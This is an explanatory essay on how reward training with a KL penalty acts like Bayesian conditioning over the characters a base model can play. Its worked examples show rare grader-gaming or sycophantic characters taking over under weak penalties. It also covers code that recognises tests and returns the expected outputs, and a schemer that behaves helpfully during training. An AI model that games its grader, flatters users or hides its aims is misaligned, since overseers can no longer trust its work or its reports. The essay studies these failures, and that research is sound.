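# Conditioning on rare high-reward outputs: which characters a language model learns to play

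## How is training on reward like conditioning on evidence?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a large collection of human writing, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document in almost any voice. They then train it further on reward. The model writes answers, a grader (a person, a learned reward model, a test suite or another language model) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is the base model's own range of outputs, reweighted by score. The reweighting follows Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence. Training on reward therefore resembles asking what the base model would have written, given that the writing scored well. Because a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, the answer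 depends on which kinds tend to score well.

### From predicting text to playing a character

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that appear in it. Base-model training raises the logarithm of this product across the training documents. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the equivalent objective of minimising the negative log-likelihood.

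Predicting text well requires some grasp of what produced it, which was mostly people, even though nothing in this objective mentions them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a short story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the network has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. The same is true of a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) adds that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a strong predictor also needs a model of the author's world and of how text gets from that world into the training data.

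A character, or persona, is a coherent set of traits, goals and beliefs that the model can simulate when it writes. The assistant that users talk to is one of these. If a base model is given a transcript of a user talking to a helpful "Assistant" that stops where the Assistant's next reply should begin, it will write a plausible reply. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Such a prompt already conditions the model in the ordinary sense of probability theory, because the model predicts what probably comes next given that the document begins this way.

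Marks and colleagues build their persona selection model on this picture. Training on text teaches the network to simulate many characters, including humans, fictional figures and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Some of the evidence comes from the networks' internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for where the Assistant lies in a "persona space" of these activations, and Marks and colleagues report that the axis it identifies also exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the Assistant, even though the stories give no direct evidence about what sort of character the Assistant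 is.

### The objective

Write x for a prompt, y for an output and r(x,y) for the grader's score. π_base(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives to y, and π(y|x) is the probability under the model in training. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The expectation runs over outputs drawn from π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

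KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

To calculate the divergence, we draw outputs from the new model, divide each output's probability under the new model by its probability under the base model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the new model keeps only one in a thousand of the base model's outputs, in their old proportions, each remaining output becomes a thousand times likelier, so the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9.

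Here β stands for optimisation pressure, so a large β means a weak penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β the same way. Many other papers use β for the penalty's coefficient, which is the inverse of β here.

The penalty is there because expected reward alone is highest for a model that puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search for good outputs is flawless. In practice, researchers have seen this as a loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

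### The target distribution

The best π under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −(1/β) · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y))] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all outputs, and divide by it:

π_target(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

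Substituting this back gives

J(π) = (1/β) · [ log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_target) ]

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So J is highest exactly when π equals π_target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same identity to show that if the network cannot represent the target exactly, the objective favours the representable distribution with the smallest KL divergence to the target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the result for agents that act over many steps, with the reward attached to the whole trajectory.

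By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The target distribution has the same form. The output y corresponds to the hypothesis, the base model's probability of y to the prior, and e^(βr) to the likelihood, so βr corresponds to a log-likelihood.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) defines the evidence as a yes-or-no event, "this was optimal", whose probability is the exponential of the reward, and then conditions on that event having happened. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must never be positive. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this requirement. The subtraction scales the exponentials and Z(x) by the same factor, so the target distribution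 doesn't change.

We can sample exactly from the target distribution by drawing outputs from the base model and keeping each one with probability e^(β(r − r_max)), where r is the output's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, the target is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

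### Strong penalties, weak penalties and pass marks

A score difference of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the lower-scoring one by e^(βΔ). Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: an ordinary one that scores 0.5, a good one that scores 0.7 and a very rare one that scores 1.

| | Ordinary (0.5) | Good (0.7) | Rare (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
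| β = 1 | 88% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| β = 10 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% |
| β = 30 | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

With a strong penalty (β near zero), every factor e^(βr) is close to one and the prior barely changes. Shapira and colleagues show that, to first order, the frequency of any behaviour shifts by β times its covariance with reward among the base model's outputs. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany high scores, whether or not it caused them. As the penalty vanishes, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep the proportions that the base model gave them. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe the case of no penalty as an infinite update that treats the observation as absolute truth.

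Many graders only pass or fail an answer. A unit test for code does so, and so does a checker of mathematical results. Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the share of the base model's outputs that pass. Each passing output gains a factor of e^β and each failing one keeps its old weight, so the pass rate under the target distribution is

p · e^β / (p · e^β + 1 − p)

If one output in a thousand passes, β = 7 raises the pass rate to about 52%, and β = 14 raises it to 99.9%. As β goes to infinity, only passing outputs remain, and their relative frequencies are unchanged. By definition, the target is then the base model conditioned on the event "this output passed". Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, to which the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, so conditioning changes the probabilities to 0.20,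 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0.

This result describes the limit as the penalty shrinks toward zero. With no penalty at all, every distribution over passing outputs earns the same perfect score, including one that always repeats a single answer. The conditioned base model then scores no better than the others, and accidents of training determine which passing outputs the model ends up producing. Dymetman argues that something similar happens with a small penalty when the network cannot represent the target exactly. In the toy case, one candidate passes 93% of the time and otherwise stays close to the conditioned base model. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Once the penalty is weak enough, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. This plausibly explains why models trained on pass/fail rewards so often lose variety.

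### Does real training condition the model?

The algebra identifies the best possible outcome of training. Whether a real training run ends up close to it is an empirical question, and Korbak distinguishes the two. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the empirical claim. It holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is well described as producing a predictive model that implements some particular conditional of the base distribution, rather than, for example, an agent of some other kind. If the hypothesis is true, developers can work out which condition a reward imposes and choose the reward accordingly. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward or something else, there is no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop it.

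They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. Training might start from a prediction of a very helpful agent and then strip away everything except that agent's goal-pursuing core, because the narrower task no longer requires general prediction. Or the condition might be so complicated to encode that training instead favors a simpler solution, an agent with some simple goal of its own that works out during training what the grader wants. A KL penalty or mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training should help prevent the first failure, because either one requires the network to remain a general predictor.

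In practice, training does not always meet the theorem's conditions. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty entirely. Developers can also limit drift by stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this makes little practical difference, although they do not believe the formal result applies to it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their theory does not yet explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

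Marks and colleagues discuss a related view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which the hypotheses are about who is writing. Given a prompt, the base model implicitly assigns probabilities to possible authors and contexts. Each training example then strengthens the hypotheses that predicted it and weakens those that did not. The formula for π_target applies prompt by prompt, so it doesn't determine the model's behavior on prompts that never came up in training, but a shift in beliefs about the author would carry over to those prompts too. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in general, which would explain why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests went on to express a desire to harm humans.

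Even so, Marks and colleagues judge the view "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the Assistant a task it likes, and if tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It continued to favor the outcome the Assistant would prefer across fifty variants, while the base model stayed close to even. A pure predictor should not assign that outcome a higher probability. Trained models also contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, which would be consistent with most of the persona view, or the network may have acquired its own mechanism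 for choosing among characters. In either case, conditioning looks like a good first approximation to what training does, but an unreliable guide to the details.

Even if the approximation holds, the reward does not always determine what the model has been conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if the reward is 1 when a cat appears in a camera frame and 0 otherwise, maximising it amounts to conditioning on a cat in the frame. If a model is rewarded for how beautiful human raters find its images, the condition could be that the world is more beautiful than usual, or that the images come from a sycophant who craves the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The score is based only on the output, and each of these sources can produce outputs that score well. When β is small, which one the model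 favours depends largely on the base model's existing tendencies. When β is large, it depends on who would have written the highest-scoring outputs, which the base model hardly ever produced.

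## When does a weak penalty let a rare character take over?

If the base model is a mixture of characters, we can calculate each character's share of the target distribution from how often the base model plays it and how its outputs score. A rare character takes over when it regularly reaches scores that the common characters almost never reach and β is large enough for this advantage to outweigh its rarity.

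### The posterior-odds rule

Suppose that, for a given prompt x, the base model picks a character c with probability p_c and then writes as that character would. If π_c(y|x) is the probability that c writes output y, then

π_base(y|x) = Σ_c p_c · π_c(y|x)

The prior weights p_c can differ from prompt to prompt, since a medical question and a request for a limerick suggest different writers. Training on reward multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), whoever wrote it. After this reweighting, character c contributes a total of p_c · M_c(β), where

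M_c(β) = the average of e^(βr(x,y)) over the outputs of c

These contributions add up to the normaliser Z(x), so the posterior weight of c is p_c · M_c(β) / Z(x). For two characters a and b the normaliser cancels:

posterior odds of a over b = (p_a / p_b) × (M_a(β) / M_b(β))

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, with M_c(β) as the likelihood. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for two individual outputs, which is the special case of two characters who each write only one output.

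The features of a character's scores that matter change with β. Expanding the logarithm gives

log M_c(β) = β · (mean reward) + (β²/2) · (variance of reward) + terms in higher powers of β

When β is small, M_c(β) depends almost entirely on the character's mean score. As β grows, variance also raises M_c(β), so if two characters have the same mean score, the one whose scores vary more gains weight relative to the other. When β is very large, M_c(β) is close to q · e^(β·r_top), where r_top is the highest score the character ever reaches and q is how often it reaches that score.

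### From traits of outputs to characters

Shapira and colleagues proved the results behind this rule. They consider any bounded quantity g(x,y) that depends only on the prompt and the output. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the average of g, at every β:

E_target[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

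The average of g under the target distribution is E_base[g · e^(βr)] / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_base[e^(βr)]. Subtracting E_base[g] and putting both terms over Z(x) gives Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x).

For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes easier to read. Let p be the share of the base model's outputs that have the trait, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among those outputs, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

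change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly disappears when the base model is already confident, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. This is true as long as m₁ and m₀ are of similar size. But once m₁ exceeds m₀ by much more than a factor of 1/p, the p · m₁ term in Z(x) dominates and the small p cancels. The change then approaches 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare trait.

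Their Theorem 2 covers strong penalties. If a trait's covariance with reward is positive on average across prompts, the trait becomes more common for every β below some threshold. On a single prompt, the covariance is positive when outputs with the trait have a higher mean reward than outputs without it. Public reward models met this condition for sycophancy on roughly 30–40% of the prompts the team tested.

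At larger β, comparing mean rewards can wrongly predict whether a trait becomes more common. In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which outputs with the trait always earn 1, while outputs without it earn a higher reward R with probability η and otherwise earn 0. Then m₁ = e^β and m₀ = (1 − η) + η·e^(βR). If ηR is less than 1, the trait has the higher average reward and becomes more common at small β, but at large β the rare high rewards make m₀ larger than m₁ and the trait becomes less common.

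Suppose the trait is agreement with a user's mistake, and set η = 0.1 and R = 2. Agreement always earns a reward of 1, while a correction earns 2 in the one case in ten where it is very well put and nothing otherwise. If the base model agrees half the time, the target distribution agrees 62% of the time at β = 1 but only 6% of the time at β = 5, where the penalty is weaker. The share of agreement falls below one half once β exceeds log 9, about 2.2. So a weak penalty can also favour honesty. It favours whichever group supplies the best-scoring outputs, and whether those outputs deserve their scores depends on how the grader's errors are distributed, especially on whether very large errors are common.

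Shapira and colleagues prove all of this for traits of outputs. A character is not a trait of an output, since a flatterer and an honest critic can write the same sentence of praise. Extending the theorems to hidden characters is a further step that their paper does not take, but it is a short one. Let g(x,y) be the probability, under the base model, that character c wrote y:

g(x,y) = p_c · π_c(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

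This quantity lies between 0 and 1, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Its average under the base model is p_c, and its average under the target distribution is p_c · M_c(β) / Z(x), which is the earlier posterior weight.

The algebra holds for any way of splitting the base model into parts, even a pointless one such as writers who like semicolons and those who don't. A split into sincere helpers and sycophants is informative only if the network has learned each one as a single pattern, so that making a character more likely in training also changes what the model does elsewhere.

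### A worked example

Suppose that the base model plays a sincere helper with probability 0.90, a sycophant with probability 0.09 and an evaluator-modeller with probability 0.01. The sincere helper's answers earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise earn 0. The sycophant's earn 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The evaluator-modeller has worked out that the grader gives a bonus of 0.2 for a certain style of presentation, and always earns 1.2. The posterior-odds rule gives these weights:

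| | Sincere helper | Sycophant | Evaluator-modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| β = 5 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.042 |
| β = 20 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| β = 40 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

At β = 20, nearly all of the sincere helper's contribution comes from its successes, which add up to 0.90 × 0.6 × e^20, or 0.54 × e^20. The evaluator-modeller contributes 0.01 × e^24, which is about 0.546 × e^20 because e^4 is about 54.6, so the two contributions are almost equal. Doubling β to 40 reduces the sincere helper's share to 2%.

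As β rises, the sycophant's weight first grows and then shrinks. The logarithm of a character's weight changes with β at a rate equal to its mean reward minus the overall mean, both taken under the target distribution for the current β. Near β = 0, the sycophant averages 0.8 and the overall mean is 0.62, so its weight grows. At high β, its successes dominate its average, which approaches 1, while the overall mean approaches 1.2, so its weight shrinks. The sycophant never gains much relative to the sincere helper. Both can earn a reward of 1, so however large β becomes, the odds of the sycophant over the helper grow by at most a factor of 0.8/0.6, from 0.10 to 0.13.

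For characters with steady scores, the takeover point is roughly the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the gap in reward. The evaluator-modeller becomes as likely as the sincere helper at β = log(54)/0.2, or about 20. If the evaluator-modeller were a hundred times rarer, with a prior of one in ten thousand, this would happen at about 43. Rarity gives limited protection because the required β grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, whereas halving the gap in reward doubles the required β. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same crossover for pairs of outputs and check it in a small simulation. One group of outputs earned 0.75 and a rarer group earned 1, with log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the base model. The formula predicts a switch at β = 7.6, and the optimal distribution did shift to favouring the rarer group between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

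Penalties in real training can be far weaker than this. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty coefficient of 0.001 as commonly used, which corresponds to β = 1000. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by about 10^43. That factor outweighs any plausible prior, so if training fully reached its target, a character with even slightly higher top scores would dominate. Training that stops early or explores poorly will fall short of the target, which leaves the prior with more influence than the formula suggests.

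Best-of-N treats the same characters differently. A developer who uses it samples N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than y. Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues states that, when there are no ties for first place,

E_best-of-N[g] − E_base[g] = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

Under best-of-N sampling, the posterior weight of character c is p_c × N × the average of U^(N−1) over c's outputs. This formula describes the sampling exactly, since there is no training run that might fail to converge. In the example, the evaluator-modeller's outputs outrank all others, so one is selected whenever any appear among the N samples. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for N = 10, 50% for N = 69 and 63% for N = 100. Because the formula depends only on how outputs rank, these figures would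 be the same if the evaluator-modeller's bonus were 0.001 instead of 0.2. No output's probability can rise by more than a factor of N, so a character with a prior of one in a million stays rare under any practical best-of-N.

### Easy tests and hard tests

When a grader only passes or fails an answer and the penalty is very weak, M_c(β) reduces to the character's pass rate, apart from a factor that all characters share. The rule becomes ordinary conditioning on a pass. Here are the same three characters on an easy test and a hard one:

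| | Sincere helper | Sycophant | Evaluator-modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pass rate, easy test | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weight after an easy pass | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Pass rate, hard test | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Weight after a hard pass | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.835 |

Passing an easy test is weak evidence about which character wrote the answer. If the sincere helper passes 60% of the time, the evaluator-modeller, which always passes, can improve its odds against the helper by at most a factor of 1/0.6. More generally, if a reward has a maximum and the sincere helper reaches it with probability q, no other character's odds against the helper can rise by more than a factor of 1/q on a single prompt, however weak the penalty. In the previous example, the sincere helper never reached the maximum of 1.2, so q was zero and the odds had no upper limit.

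On the hard test, q is 0.001 and the ceiling is 1,000. An example could be a programming task with faulty tests, where honest code passes only by luck and code written to satisfy the tests passes half the time. The evaluator-modeller's odds against the sincere helper rise by a factor of 500, and the evaluator-modeller ends up with most of the weight.

Whether a rare character takes over depends on how rare a high score is for the sincere helper compared with the others, not on difficulty alone. If all three characters passed once in a thousand attempts, a pass would be just as rare, but the weights would stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the sincere helper could pass the hard test one time in ten, with nothing else changed, its weight after a pass would be 0.95. It would stay ahead of the evaluator-modeller at any pass rate above about 0.6%.

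The same reward can select different characters as a model improves or as its tasks become harder. When skilled, honest work often passes a test, conditioning on a pass leaves the prior over characters mostly unchanged. But if developers make the test so hard that honest work almost never passes while some trick still does, a pass becomes strong evidence of the trick.

### Characters that score alike

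Two characters who write the same outputs on the training prompts have the same M_c(β) at every β, so the odds between them never change. Suppose four fifths of the evaluator-modeller's prior weight belongs to a character who studies the grader in order to please people, and one fifth to a reward-seeker who wants the score itself. If they write identical answers, their weights at β = 40 are about 0.78 and 0.20, still four to one. The same applies to a sincere helper and a schemer who behaves helpfully throughout training for its own reasons. Characters whose outputs differ also keep their prior odds if their rewards have the same distribution.

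*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives that outputs with equal reward keep their base-model proportions, whatever that reward is. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that weakening the penalty does not promote a rare output over a common one with the same score. A rare character therefore needs higher scores than the common ones to take over.

Real training can still break such ties. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. If characters with equal scores behave like these numbers, training may well increase the more common character's lead. That would favor the sincere helper over a schemer who imitates it, though an occasional run could settle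 on the schemer.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue from a similar tie that a KL penalty offers less protection than it appears to. Their idealised base model is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, with more prior weight on shorter programs. For any predictor that imitates a trusted human, the mixture also contains a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, then acts to get a high reward. Until that event, both programs predict the training data equally well, so the data cannot change the odds between them. The switching program therefore keeps a share of the weight that depends on the length of its extra code, however safely the human behaved. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this improvement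 is extraordinarily slow. Real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors, but the proof shows that imitating safe behaviour perfectly in familiar situations need not rule out a different character in new ones.

### One character for many tasks

So far we have treated each prompt separately. Now suppose the model does ten easy tasks and passes them all. The answer depends on whether the base model picks a new character for each task or keeps the same one throughout.

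With a fresh choice each time, every task is a separate update from the same prior. The weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 on each of the ten tasks, and they would be the same on each of ten thousand. With one shared character, the evidence accumulates:

posterior weight of c ∝ p_c × M_c,1(β) × M_c,2(β) × … × M_c,10(β)

Here M_c,i(β) is the character's average of e^(βr) on task i, and the formula assumes that a character's results on different tasks are independent. Conditioning on ten passes multiplies the sincere helper's prior of 0.90 by 0.6^10 (about 0.006) and the sycophant's prior of 0.09 by 0.8^10 (about 0.107), and leaves the evaluator-modeller's at 0.01. After normalising, the weights are 0.22, 0.38 and 0.40, respectively.

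The sincere helper has lost its lead because of a difference in pass rates that hardly mattered on one task. The sycophant overtakes it at the ninth pass, and the evaluator-modeller overtakes both at the tenth. After twenty passes the evaluator-modeller holds 0.90 of the weight. The ceiling of 1/q from the previous examples becomes 1/q^n after n tasks, so even frequent honest success gives little protection against a shared character who succeeds every time.

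The shared version is exact if the tasks form one episode with one total reward and the base model stays in character throughout. If the tasks are separate prompts, each with its own target, the evidence accumulates only if the network carries one estimate of its character from prompt to prompt.

The KL penalty is also surprisingly cheap for a character who persists. The base model gives every output y at least p_c times the probability that character c gives it, because c is one part of the mixture. It follows that

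KL(π_c ‖ π_base) ≤ log(1/p_c)

For the evaluator-modeller, this bound is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). It covers the whole episode, whatever its length. The model is penalised once for switching character, then receives the higher reward on every later step with no further penalty.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. An automatic classifier set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent's total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The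 agent also switched to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its KL allowance on the first few silent turns, after which the base model also predicted more silence. Agents limited to 10 nats shifted towards the same behavior with moderate success.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a pattern found in one out of about 22,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The base model gave this pattern a higher probability than human behaviour justified, and training made it more common. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases. In longer conversations, silent turns were about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and more frequent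 with a 20-nat budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Silence is a simple habit rather than a character that has a model of the grader, so the experiment does not show which characters training favours. It does support the claims that switching adds to the divergence only once and that developers should look at the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token.

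### Is weak-penalty training like seeing each example fifty times?

A reader of *Conditioning Predictive Models* commented that reinforcement learning matches Bayesian updating only with a fairly restrictive KL penalty. The reader suggested that training with the much weaker penalties used in practice might resemble updating on an imaginary dataset that contains each example fifty times. Hudson, a co-author, agreed that the match is only approximate until training has run for enough steps, and left the speed of convergence as an open question. That reply addresses how close training has come to its target, but the comment also raises the question of what the target is.

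For a single output, counting the same score fifty times is exactly equivalent to multiplying β by fifty, because it raises the likelihood e^(βr) to the fiftieth power, which gives e^(50βr). In the worked example with the 0.2 bonus, increasing β fiftyfold, from 0.8 to 40, raises the evaluator-modeller's weight from 0.015 to 0.98. Under strict conditioning on a pass, counting the same pass again changes nothing, because every failing output has already been removed.

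When the character is hidden, fifty fresh answers from one shared character have a different effect from one answer at fifty times the pressure. At β = 0.8, the odds of the sycophant against the sincere helper are 0.11, and multiplying β by fifty raises them only to their ceiling of 0.13. Fifty fresh answers at the original β multiply the prior odds of 0.10 by (M_sycophant/M_sincere)^50, which makes the sycophant about 74 times as likely as the sincere helper. High pressure on one answer favours the character with the best scores, even if it reaches them only occasionally, while many answers favour the character who scores well consistently.

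If a text is evidence about which of two characters wrote it, each copy multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two characters would write it. With a ratio of 4 to 3, fifty copies shift the odds by a factor of about 1.8 million. A careful reasoner would count the copies once, because they are not independent. Nothing built into a network makes it do the same when it passes repeatedly over the same successful outputs, so it could assign a character a far higher probability than the evidence warrants.

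The number of training steps can play the same role as β. An algorithm without a KL penalty might multiply each output's probability by e^(ηr) at each step and then renormalise. After t steps it reaches the target distribution for β = ηt, so the effective β keeps growing as long as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that, under idealised learning, the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly. On this account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning.

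In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) changed how rewards are turned into updates. In certain settings, a given reward then moves the model a fixed distance from its starting point instead of pushing it further each time, which is closer to counting each piece of evidence once. In their experiments with neural networks, the model did not collapse onto a single output, but it remained unclear whether and where it would converge.

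## Does a very high score show a better answer or a misjudged one?

The calculations so far took each character's scores as given. To infer a character from a high score, we also need to know what produced the score. Suppose a model submits a bug fix that passes every test. The fix may be correct, which would show skill. It may be wrong but have passed an unreliable test by luck. The tests may not cover the case that the fix breaks, which would be a grader error. Or the code may recognise the tests and return whatever they expect, which would be deliberate exploitation. Exploitation is direct evidence of a character that models the grader, while luck and grader error may be no evidence of which character wrote the answer.

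### Two imperfect graders

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Kwa and Thomas split an answer's score U into its true quality V and an error X, so that U = V + X. They ask what happens to the average V among answers that score at least t, as t grows. They first assume that V and X are independent, so the quality of an answer doesn't affect how badly the grader misjudges it.

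Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two graders. The first is always noisy: its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The second is exactly right 99% of the time, but on the remaining 1% of answers it adds an error of at least 1, which exceeds x with probability 1/x². The average quality of the answers above each threshold is:

| Score at least | Always noisy | Usually right, sometimes very wrong |
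|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.02 |

The second grader is much better on ordinary answers and almost useless on extreme ones. With the first grader, quality keeps rising with the score, although most of the score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for quality's share of an unusually high score when the variables are normal: Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). For the first grader that share is one fifth, so answers that score exactly 10 have an average quality of 2.

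### Which tail is heavier?

The difference depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem for each case. Both theorems require V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean.

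The heavy-tailed theorem requires X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and V to have a tail lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Then the average of V, given a score of at least t, returns to its ordinary average as t grows. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, meaning only that selecting for high scores does not raise the average of V in this limit.

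An answer of quality v reaches the threshold t if the error X is at least t − v. Conditioning on reaching t therefore weights each v by P(X ≥ t − v). When X has a heavy tail and t is large, this probability is nearly the same for every moderate v because the tail falls off slowly, so the distribution of ordinary quality levels barely changes. The proof also shows that the other cases contribute almost nothing. Very bad answers require even larger errors, answers with fairly high quality and a fairly large error require two rare events at once, and answers good enough to reach t without any error are far rarer than errors of that size.

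The light-tailed theorem requires P(X > t + 1) to become negligible compared with P(X > t) as t grows, as it does for normal errors. An answer that is one unit better needs one unit less error to reach the same score, and that extra unit of error becomes increasingly unlikely as t grows. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers then grows without bound.

The heavy-tailed result also applies to characters. If the errors don't depend on who is writing, and the quality of every character's answers has a much lighter tail than the errors, all characters pass a very high threshold at nearly the same rate. The posterior weights on the characters are then almost the same as the prior weights. An extreme score from such a grader is evidence of a grading error and provides almost no information about which character wrote the answer.

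Independence between the grader's errors and answer quality is a strong assumption. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that superhumanly clever manipulation, unlike random noise, would break the usual relation between a judge's opinion and the truth. Kwa and colleagues also show that the light-tailed result is fragile. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the grader makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre answers (those with quality between −1 and 1) but scores all other answers perfectly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. They give the limiting average quality as 0, but it is 1, because answers at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error to reach a high score. Either way, average quality stops rising as scores increase, whereas it would keep rising if the grader made the same normal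 errors on every answer.

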